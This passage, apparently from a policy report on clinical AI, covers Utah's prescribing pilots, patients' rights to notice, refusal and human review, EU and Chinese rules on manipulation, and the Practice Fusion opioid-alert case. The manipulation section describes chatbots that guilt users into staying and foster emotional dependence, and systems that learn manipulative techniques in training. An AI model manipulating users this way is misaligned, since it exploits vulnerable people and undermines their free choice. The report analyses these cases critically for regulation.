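Utah has already widened the scope of its pilots by allowing Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's software goes furthest because it scores acne from photographs of the patient's face and also issues a first prescription.

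This partly fits the creep that Mello predicted, since the state went from allowing renewals to allowing first prescriptions in nine months. But no company quietly added a new function to an approved product. Each pilot has its own agreement and limits, and Nolla may prescribe only eight creams and gels. The table compares the three prescribing pilots with the most detailed public terms.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
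|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe for it |
| Doctor reviews before sending | First 250 renewals in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Every case, then 5–10% a month | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to leave the first phase | Contract gives no figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

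Legion's figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Nolla's patient numbers from HealthDay. Doctronic's 91% would fail both other companies' tests, and its 97% after a second opinion would pass only Nolla's. A pass mark therefore means little until the state specifies whose agreement counts and what happens when two doctors disagree.

A lower pass mark for acne cream than for psychiatric drugs makes sense, because the cream's most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's rule on hard stops, cases where the patient should not have the drug at all, is a better safety test than average agreement because it counts the errors that matter most. But 100 patients may include very few such cases. If there were five and the software caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

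### What the permitted tasks share

All these pilots confine the software to a narrow task, exclude the highest-risk patients or drugs, and require it to hand difficult cases to a person. Legion's software, for example, must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. The policy office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

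The retinal screener follows the same pattern, with the further advantage that a specialist can check its answer against the eye. In 2018, the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, as the first such device to give a result without a doctor reading the images. In its main trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

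Those figures measure accuracy, which the Utah results do not. The reading centre had better information than the software, while Doctronic's reviewers had only what the software gave them. The trial also showed that the software missed about 13 in every 100 people who had the disease, so a clinic can decide whether that rate is tolerable. Nobody can yet make the same judgement about renewals. A comparable study would give independent doctors each patient's full record and a fresh blood test, and count how often the software had renewed a drug it should not have.

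Payment for retinal software is also becoming routine. In July 2026, Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, which would include retinal imaging AI from 2027, according to Holland & Knight.

### Access and the doctors' objection

Doctors' organisations object to the principle as well as the details. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever somebody makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". In October he said AI tools that practise medicine alone should meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he did not think they could. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to Utah's medical board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Both organisations have an interest in the matter,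 but they may still be right about the risks.

In its proposal for the pilot, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the medical board compared the software with a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. Some get a quickly signed renewal, and others run out of tablets. Software that asked every patient about side effects could be safer than either, even if it were worse than a good doctor with time to spare.

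That argument is plausible but untested. The policy office said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock availability, help in several languages and more thorough histories. The published results do not support Oskowitz's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", because they did not compare patient outcomes between the AI and doctors. The first phase cannot do much to relieve the shortage of doctors, because a doctor still has to read every renewal. Most of the promised saving would come in the later phases, for which there is the least evidence on safety.

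## What control does the patient have?

Patients in Utah's Doctronic pilot can ask for a doctor at any point. Elsewhere, a patient's control over clinical AI depends mostly on general laws about medical consent and personal data. A patient might want to know that AI is being used, to refuse it, to have a person make or review the decision, and to set the goals of a device she uses herself. She can have some of these powers without the others. For example, someone with an insulin pump knows that software sets her doses and can take the pump off, but she may be unable to change its target glucose level.

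### Knowing that AI is used

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act seem designed for patients. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the main elements of a decision and the system's role in it, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

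Neither provision applies to most medical devices. Both cover only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, while AI medical devices usually count as high-risk through Annex I. A hospital using the retinal screener or the sepsis alert would therefore have no duties to its patients under either article.

Annex III includes a few health uses, such as emergency triage, health insurance pricing and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare. If software put a patient at the back of an emergency department queue, the patient could demand an explanation, but a patient whose eye disease the screener missed could not. A difference in risk doesn't seem to justify treating them differently. Article 50 separately requires chatbots, including medical ones, to make clear that they are AI.

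The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, fills part of the gap. If an organisation makes a significant decision by purely automated means, it must tell the person and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 ruling on a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining how the system used her data in terms she can understand, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

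Some American states have more direct rules. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose that they are using AI in a patient's care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The Texas rule would cover the retinal screener, but California's would not, because the screener grades photographs and doesn't write messages.

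The UK's National Commission recommended what MHRA calls an "expectation to be informed", under which the health service would keep patients informed in a proportionate way. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* described this as a possible right to know, but an expectation is weaker than a right unless a patient can enforce it. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Another recommendation, HTN reported, is for the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together healthcare organisations across the UK so that patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. A patient who doesn't know that AI was involved would find it harder to seek redress for its mistakes.

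Telling patients about the AI can also do some harm. Eastern Eye cites a University of Edinburgh study which found that people could be less willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as past drug use, if they knew AI was processing the consultation. This gives some support to Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's worry that patients will silence themselves. Keeping quiet about the software would be a poor remedy, since the doctor would get the information by hiding something the patient cares about. She could instead offer to switch off an AI note-taker for part of the conversation, though she may not be able to switch off other AI tools.

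### Refusing it

A competent adult can refuse medical treatment. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine, requires free and informed consent to any intervention. The Council of Europe's *Recommendations for common ethical standards for trustworthy AI* quotes the view that such rights may apply directly in the law of countries that have ratified the treaty. The UK has not ratified it, but its courts also protect consent. Since the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* judgment in 2015, UK doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

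These rules cover what clinicians do to the patient, and they don't clearly extend to the tools clinicians use to make decisions. Clinicians don't ask for a patient's consent before looking up a dose in a reference book. AI might be different where it replaces a person. A patient could reasonably want to know how often the retinal screener misses disease before relying on an all-clear, particularly if a specialist could look at her photographs instead. Whether a court would agree probably depends on how the specialist's error rate compares with the screener's.

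Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020), in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They give three reasons:

- Doctors help patients to work out what they value and to act on it, and software may not.
- AI systems can be biased and opaque.
- A patient may have rational concerns about what AI will do to healthcare and to society.

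The first reason is strong for treatment planning but weak for grading a photograph, where there is little to discuss. The second applies to doctors too, since they have biases and can't always explain their judgements, but it is stronger for a patient from a group on whom nobody has tested the software. The third is the most unusual, because one patient's refusal won't stop hospitals from adopting AI and so can't be justified by its effects. But patients don't legally have to justify a refusal in this way.

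The main objection is that refusing AI could mean worse or slower care. A patient may accept that for herself, just as she may refuse an operation that would help her. The harder problem arises when she asks for a specialist in place of the software, because the clinic then has to provide one, using time that other patients need.

A health service cannot safely promise patients a human alternative to AI without finding out how many would choose it. Suppose a retinal screening service photographs 1,000 patients a month, and its specialist has time to read 200 sets of photographs. If 5% of patients refuse the software, she has 50 sets to read, about a week's work. If 32% refuse, she has 320, and the backlog grows by 120 every month. *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that 32% of the UK public said they would not use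 a proposed AI "Doctor in Your Pocket" for non-urgent care. That is an advice app, so the share who would refuse retinal screening software might be much lower.

Refusal can also be impractical. A radiologist quoted by TechRound points out that hospitals can't always apply AI to some patients' records and not others. Radiologists often don't meet the patient and may not know what she told her specialist. A hospital would have to record the refusal and pass it to every department whose software might process her data.

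A right to refuse therefore makes most sense where the software replaces a person and a person is still available, as with the retinal screener. It is much less useful for the sepsis alert, which adds monitoring to what staff already do. A patient who opted out would usually lose a safeguard without getting more attention from a doctor.

### Getting a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which generally need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the organisation relies on consent, the patient can still obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

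Article 22 excludes many decisions because it covers only those that are "solely" automated. It doesn't normally apply to a sepsis flag, for example, because a doctor decides how to respond. But the doctor's involvement has to be meaningful, and approving an output every 18 seconds may not be enough. The Court of Justice widened the article's scope in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an opioid risk score like NarxCare's might count in Europe if doctors nearly always followed it. In 2025 the UK Parliament replaced Article 22 with rules that depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and it kept tighter limits for decisions that use health data.

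Of the three devices, the retinal screener fits Article 22 best when it gives an all-clear, because no clinician reads the photographs and the result determines whether the patient sees a specialist. But the right to contest the result won't help the people who need it most, those with early disease whom the software wrongly clears. They usually see well, so they have no reason to object. A clinic would protect them better by having a specialist re-read a random sample of all-clears, because that check doesn't depend on patients suspecting a problem.

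Article 22 is poorly suited to the insulin doser. A pump that recalculates the dose every five minutes makes 96 automated decisions in an eight-hour night, all based on health data. The wearer can consent to this when she starts using the pump, but no one could review each dose at her request.

In a second paper from 2020, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm say that to contest a diagnosis, patients would need information about how the system uses data, its potential biases, its performance, and how it shares work with health professionals. For the retinal screener, a clinic could give most of this on one page, including how often the software misses disease and whether a person will also look at the photographs. Article 86 of the AI Act requires less, even for the systems it covers, because an explanation of the system's role in one decision need not include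 its error rate.

### Setting the goals of one's own device

The law helps patients least with the fourth power. Device regulators ask whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, and the manufacturer chooses that use and the settings that go with it. Informed consent lets the wearer accept or reject the pump as it is, but doesn't entitle her to a different target.

The glucose target matters because wearers have different reasons to prefer a higher or lower one. A lower target reduces the risk of long-term damage to the eyes and kidneys, but leaves less room before glucose falls too low. A woman who lives alone and has slept through alarms might want the pump to aim for 130 mg/dL. Another who is trying to conceive might want 100, because high glucose early in pregnancy can harm the baby. If the pump offers only 110 and 120, neither woman can set the target she wants, though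 both can switch the pump off.

Manufacturers reasonably limit the choice of targets because they have tested the algorithm only within a certain range. Some people with diabetes found the limits too tight and built their own dosing systems from open-source software. They gained much more control over the target, but took on checks that a manufacturer would normally do. A wider range of tested targets, with a clinician's advice on the extremes, would suit most wearers better.

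### What patients say they want

The most careful evidence on British opinion comes from *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). It combines annual polling by the Health Foundation, a charity, with a deliberation, in which members of the public learn about a subject and discuss it before reaching a view. The deliberation consisted of three workshops, online and in person, in March and April 2026, with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff who broadly reflected the population (Ipsos, *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*).

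Most participants conditionally supported AI in healthcare. Accuracy was their top priority, and they considered human oversight critical. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk, and they didn't want any group to receive worse care because of AI.

A deliberation shows how people reason once they know something about a subject, but it can't measure how many people in the country agree. Even if the 78 had been a random sample, any percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 points. None of the three places is in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The participants were also discussing regulators' priorities, and a person can want a doctor to check the software without wanting a personal right to refuse it.

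Larger surveys had similar results. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025. According to Clinical Services Journal, 38% of the public expected AI to improve care, 19% expected it to make care worse, and people put safety and human oversight ahead of speed. In a December 2025 poll of 2,214 adults, respondents found every proposed use of AI less acceptable without human oversight, and acceptance fell most for the riskier clinical uses.

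People who tell a pollster that oversight matters more than speed don't have to wait for the slower option they choose. King's Health Partners (2026) found that a quarter of people who had turned to AI for health advice did so because they were waiting too long for the NHS. Some of them might well give a pollster the same answer.

In a survey by the Patients Association, a charity, 71% of the 243 respondents thought it very important to be told when AI is used in their care, according to Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*. Almost half believed AI had already been used in their care. The survey was small and run by a campaigning charity, so it may have attracted people who already felt strongly. The charity also wants a public list of approved tools that explains what each one does, what it has been tested for and what its limitations are.

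The Commission reports hearing from more than 12,000 people. Most of them probably answered a survey, so the total shows breadth more than depth. From this work, MHRA identifies strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and transparency about when and how AI is used as the three conditions for public support. A right to refuse is not among them, although participants in online workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities wanted to be able to speak to a person and opt out where needed. There is therefore good evidence that the public wants notice and oversight, but only thin evidence that it wants each patient to have a right to refuse.

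### When the doctor and the patient disagree

Most rules on human oversight assume that the doctor's control protects the patient. Usually it does, but the two can want different things.

Suppose software recommends halving a patient's dose of a blood pressure drug because her readings have been low. She wants the lower dose because the tablets make her dizzy. Her doctor overrules the software because the patient had a stroke last year and the doctor thinks the full dose will help prevent another. The AI Act protects the doctor's power to do this, but the patient has no power to make the doctor follow the recommendation. She can take the full dose or refuse the drug, but English courts don't let patients insist on a treatment that the doctor considers clinically unsuitable.

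The doctor may be right, especially if the software didn't know about the stroke. But if she never mentions the recommendation, the patient won't know there was a case for a lower dose. The doctor should at least explain why she rejected it and, if the patient wants a second opinion, help arrange one. That takes time, which gives a busy doctor one more reason to follow the software.

The other kind of conflict starts with the software's design. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall criticises Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer treatment adviser, for ranking treatments by how well they prolonged life, when patients may care about other things. If one treatment offers 24 months with severe side effects and another offers 20 months with mild ones, software that maximises survival will rank the first higher. But a patient who thinks a month on the first is worth less than about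 83% (20 ÷ 24) of a month on the second would be better off with the second.

A doctor who knows her patient well might correct the ranking. But she might also rank survival first, as the software does, and then her approval gives the patient no more control. McDougall proposes that designers make such systems flexible about values, so that a patient's priorities can change the order of the options. The software would have to include questions about how much patients mind each side effect. Patients would have to answer these themselves, because a doctor who answers for them may enter her own priorities without noticing.

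## What counts as manipulation by a clinical system, and which rules forbid it?

Software that ranks cancer treatments by survival steers doctors and patients even when all its figures are correct. Few people would call that manipulation, but many more would if a drug company had paid for the ranking. Anyone who wants to forbid manipulation therefore has to distinguish it from the ordinary ways clinicians and devices influence people.

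### Informing, nudging and manipulating

Suppose a company designs an app to keep a patient taking her blood pressure tablets. The company could try to influence her in several ways:

- Inform: show her that the tablets lower her ten-year risk of a stroke from 5 in 100 to 4 in 100.
- Persuade: argue that this matters because she wants to stay well enough to look after her grandchildren.
- Nudge: preselect "renew" on the screen, which changes how the choice looks without removing any option.
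- Deceive: tell her that one missed dose doubles her risk, when it doesn't.
- Manipulate: work out from her messages when she is most frightened about her health, and send the warnings then.

There is no sharp line between these. The company could truthfully tell her that the tablets cut her risk by a fifth, and it might choose that wording because it sounds much more impressive than one fewer stroke per 100 people.

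In an influential account, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, where the person doesn't notice how she is being swayed. Persuasion appeals openly to reasons and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but in both cases the person can tell what is happening. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three define online manipulation as using digital technology to secretly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They think the loss of autonomy is a deeper harm than any financial loss.

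This explains what is wrong with the timed warnings. Each may be accurate, but the patient doesn't know why it arrived at that moment, and she might discount it if she did. It also explains why a preselected button that she can plainly see is less troubling.

The account has trouble explaining open pressure. A chatbot might answer a goodbye by saying how much it will miss the user. She can see that the message is meant to keep her talking, but may stay anyway out of guilt. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation isn't always hidden but is always careless, because the manipulator picks a method for its effect and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This fits software well, because a company can train a chatbot to lengthen conversations without intending to mislead anyone, yet never check whether the messages give users a good reason to stay.

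Klenk's test may catch too much, though. If a company tests twenty accurate reminders and keeps the one that gets the most patients to take their tablets, it has also chosen by effect, yet the winning message could be a plain statement of the stroke risk. For clinical systems, it seems best to treat secrecy as strong evidence of manipulation but not a requirement, since someone in distress may recognise pressure and still be unable to resist it. The EU AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, similarly includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

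### The elements of Article 5

The AI Act bans harmful manipulation and deception in Article 5(1)(a), and harmful exploitation of vulnerable people in Article 5(1)(b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, whereas Article 14 will not apply to medical devices until much later. The bans cover any AI system placed on the market or used in the EU, so a wellness app can break them even if no regulator treats it as a medical device. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

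The AI Act's bans are worded generally, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A ban applies only if all its elements are present and a plausible causal link connects them.

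The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, none of which the Act defines. The European Commission interprets subliminal techniques as those that work outside a person's awareness, such as flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation, because a system can learn it in training. A chatbot that makes things up by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but the Commission is less lenient when the provider intends the chatbot for a sensitive area such as health.

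The technique must also have the object or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so either intent or effect is enough for this element. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The provider's good intentions are no defence if the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, and one could reasonably expect a heart attack to follow.

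A technique counts as distortion only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, though they may consider a particular person if the system tailors its messages to her. For an alert aimed at doctors, the benchmark would presumably be the average doctor, who is harder to fool about medicine than the average patient. If the supplier aimed the alert at exhausted doctors on night shifts, a regulator could reasonably consider how those doctors would react instead.

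Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not qualify. The person harmed need not be the person whose behaviour changed, which matters in medicine because software that misleads a doctor may harm her patient.

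Article 5(1)(b) requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm requirement as Article 5(1)(a), but it doesn't require a special technique or proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision suffered. Illness is not on the list, though disability includes long-term mental impairments. Someone with chronic severe depression would therefore probably qualify, while someone frightened by last week's test result would not. Loneliness doesn't count either, although exploiting it can still breach Article 5(1)(a).

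### The exception for treatment

Some treatments work partly by bypassing a patient's conscious judgement. Recital 29 therefore says that the bans should not affect medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards. It gives explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative as an example of those standards. The European Commission's guidelines describe such consent as a condition of use. A clinic might therefore use subliminal cues in rehabilitation if patients had expressly agreed to them.

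The exception is legally weak because it appears only in a recital, which can guide how courts read a law but cannot override its articles. Its limits are also loose, since a clinic doesn't have to show that no less intrusive treatment would work unless medical standards already require this. Consent may also mean little on a psychiatric ward, where a patient might reasonably fear that refusing would delay her discharge.

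Providers may rarely need the exception, since the bans do not cover a system that does no significant harm. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users away from smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. On Susser and colleagues' account, that chatbot could still be manipulating its users, though for their own good. Although Article 5 is meant to protect autonomy, in practice it mostly protects people from the harm that losing autonomy may cause. A provider would still have to comply with data protection, consumer and medical law.

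### Four cases

The table applies Article 5 to four hypothetical products, assuming that each counts as an AI system.

| Case | Prohibited technique? | Impaired decision? | Significant harm? | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that stresses the risks of missed doses | Not if accurate and open | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Default quantity on a doctor's order screen | Arguable | Usually not | Depends on the drug | Probably not |
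| Therapy chatbot that discourages a user from leaving | Yes, if it exploits guilt or attachment | Depends on the pressure | Likely if it delays urgent help | Sometimes |
| Alert secretly paid for by a drug maker | Yes, if it misleads the doctor | Yes, if she would have chosen differently | Likely for an opioid | Sometimes |

The reminder is ordinary persuasion, because the patient knows the app is meant to get her to take her tablets and the message gives her a relevant reason. EU consumer law, on which the European Commission draws here, treats even correct information as misleading if its presentation distorts the decision, so "a fifth lower" could be a problem. But taking a prescribed tablet seldom does significant harm, so the reminder would normally fall outside the prohibition even if the number were presented misleadingly.

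The company might not escape the ban if it exaggerated the danger of a missed dose and frightened patients into taking tablets that were making them faint. The harm from falls would then be serious and foreseeable. The company could reduce that risk by telling patients to call a doctor if they feel dizzy, and the Commission counts such preventive measures in a provider's favour.

The order screen is a nudge. Suppose it proposes ten opioid tablets after minor surgery, and the doctor can type another number. If the hospital has fixed the number at ten, the screen probably isn't AI at all, because the Act's definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If a model chooses the number for each patient, Article 5 applies, but the doctor can see the number and quickly change it. It would be hard to show that a visible number appreciably impairs a doctor's ability to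 decide, even though defaults work partly through inertia and so could be said to exploit a bias.

A default of sixty tablets would meet the harm test in Article 5 much more easily, but the doctor would have just as much chance to change it. The article is therefore badly suited to dangerous defaults. A notified body or a hospital safety committee could deal with them better by asking whether the number is clinically justified.

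The therapy chatbot is harder to judge. Suppose a user types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will feel abandoned. The message exploits attachment, so it is manipulative whether or not she sees through it. If she stays for ten minutes and sleeps badly, the harm is too small for the ban to apply. If the same messages persuade her night after night that only the chatbot understands her, and she stops seeing her doctor while suicidal, the ban would probably apply. Similarly, the European Commission accepts an engaging, human-like design in companion apps, but not fostering an emotional dependence that could lead to suicidal behaviour.

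Her circumstances also affect which ban applies. If she is fifteen, or has a long-term mental illness that the chatbot exploits, a regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) without proving that her ability to make an informed decision suffered. Therapists also discourage patients from giving up, and if she wanted to abandon a twelve-week course in week three, a message explaining why the later sessions matter would be persuasion. The provider might cite this practice in its defence, but it does not justify using guilt to keep her in a conversation at midnight, because no recognised medical standard requires that.

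The paid alert comes closest to hidden influence. The doctor sees advice to consider a drug and assumes that it reflects the medical evidence, but the drug's manufacturer helped write the criteria. Practice Fusion, an American supplier of record software, took money from an opioid maker for such alerts. Not disclosing the sponsor could make the advice deceptive, and if patients become addicted, the harm to "another person" is significant.

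If the alert instead promoted an expensive statin over a cheap one that works equally well, the deception would be identical, but each patient might lose only a few euros a month, or nothing if an insurer paid. A regulator could add up the losses across many patients, because scale counts, but the case would be much weaker. A simple alert that appears whenever a patient reports pain above a fixed score might not even count as AI. American law addresses the problem more directly through the federal Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids paying someone to recommend products that federal health programmes cover. A prosecutor has to prove a corrupt payment, but not harm to any patient.

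It is unclear how strictly regulators will interpret these rules. The European Commission thinks the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. A year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement of Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### China's rules and the American bans on false credentials

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules specifically for software that behaves like a person. According to Just Security, the rules cover public services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the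 risks the agencies had in mind.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services forbid providers from using emotional manipulation to induce irrational decisions or infringe users' rights and interests, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*. Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*). The rules took effect on 15 July.

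The therapy chatbot would face much greater legal risk in China than in the EU. A Chinese regulator could check whether it has a working exit, without waiting for evidence that anyone had suffered significant harm. The ban on inducing irrational decisions is vaguer, since a doctor and patient may disagree about whether it is irrational to stop a drug because it makes her tired. The Chinese rules would do little about the order screen or the paid alert, since neither imitates a person or forms an emotional relationship with the doctor.

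Several American states target one form of deception, software presented as a licensed professional. California extended its restrictions on professional titles to AI from January 2026, so a company may not use terms, letters or phrases implying that its chatbot holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. Nevada forbids companies to represent that their AI can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Illinois goes further and restricts the use of AI to provide therapy.

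Bans on false credentials are fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can read the advertisements and ask the chatbot whether it is a doctor. They are also useful because claimed credentials probably affect how much users trust the advice. But a chatbot can state that it is software in every message and still make a user feel guilty for leaving, and none of the four products above needs to claim a licence in order to work. The European Commission similarly recognises that labels make deception less likely, but that a labelled chatbot can still fall under Article 5 if it distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

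A 2025 Utah law regulates sponsorship, but only in mental health chatbots. A supplier that advertises a product in a conversation must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. Extending this rule to doctors' software would remove most of the secrecy from the paid alert, whether the drug was an opioid or a statin.

### Could a standard test for manipulation?

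In 2017, IEEE, the engineers' professional association, began project P7008 on "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other intelligent or autonomous systems. Its scope defines nudges to include overt or hidden suggestions and manipulations that designers use to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual meaning, under which a nudge leaves every option open and need not be hidden. The project does not appear to have published a standard.

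No medical device standard discussed so far sets a testable limit on manipulation. The IEC's report on autonomy and ISO/IEC's specification on controllability concern who performs a task and who can take over. Usability engineering covers mistakes in using a device, but a doctor who accepts a sponsored recommendation is using the screen as its designer intended. The risk management standard, ISO 14971, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a manufacturer should consider manipulation that could lead to an overdose, but a loss of free choice is not a harm in itself.

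Some limits would be simple to write. A standard could require a therapy chatbot to let users leave within two taps and to send them no further messages that evening. A tester could check both requirements in an afternoon.

Measuring hidden influence would take an experiment. A manufacturer could show doctors the same alert on simulated cases, randomly naming the sponsor in half of them. Suppose doctors choose the drug in 12% of cases without the sponsor's name and 7% with it. The five-point gap would estimate how much of the alert's influence depends on concealment. If the decisions were independent, about 535 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The committee would still have to choose the largest acceptable gap, and it is hard to see why a sponsored alert should be allowed any. Since no finite experiment can prove that a gap is exactly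 zero, requiring the sponsor's name on every alert would be cheaper and more reliable than testing for the effect of leaving it out.

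## What is known about clinical software steering doctors and patients?

The best evidence on sponsored alerts comes from a criminal investigation. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free health records software and made money from advertisers and drug companies. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that, by the company's own count, roughly 30,000 practices came to use the software.

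### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

In 2013 Practice Fusion began discussing alerts with an opioid maker. One early idea was to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but the companies dropped it and designed alerts to sell more opioids, as Practice Fusion admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). A later charging document, the department's *Information*, identifies the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin. Purdue wanted more prescriptions for its extended-release opioids, which earned it more money than immediate-release ones. Extended-release opioids also act for longer and carry a greater risk of fatal overdose.

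Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alerts would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They kept these figures out of the written proposal and explained them in person. Purdue paid $959,700 from its marketing budgets, under a contract that said the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of Purdue's products. Before the companies signed it, a Purdue marketing executive with no expertise in treating pain had proposed changes to the draft alerts that would make doctors more likely to prescribe extended-release opioids.

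The software used three alerts:

1. It prompted the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If high scores continued, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it prompted a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

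The menu had nine entries, including physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist. Short-acting and extended-release opioids shared one entry, and nothing marked them as a last resort. National guidelines published in March 2016 advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start any opioid in its immediate-release form, and to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alerts and left this advice out.

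The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the charges against Purdue, prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts. That estimate may be too high, because clinicians who treat more patients in pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids.

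A doctor could still close the menu or choose physical therapy. But she could override only one decision at a time, while Purdue had influenced which patients triggered an alert and what the menu offered. The alerts carried no brand, so she had little reason to suspect that a marketing department had helped design them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power but lacked the knowledge to use it well.

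The doctor could not have learned this from experience either, because the effect on her own prescribing would have been too small to notice. If there were fewer than 100,000 extra prescriptions, that is less than one for every 2,300 alerts. The alerts had reached 97,000 clinicians by the end of November 2016, so the average was about one extra prescription per clinician, or fewer, in almost three years. The two companies had the data to see the effect, but the poster they presented at a public symposium left out prescriptions. It reported that the share of care plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%.

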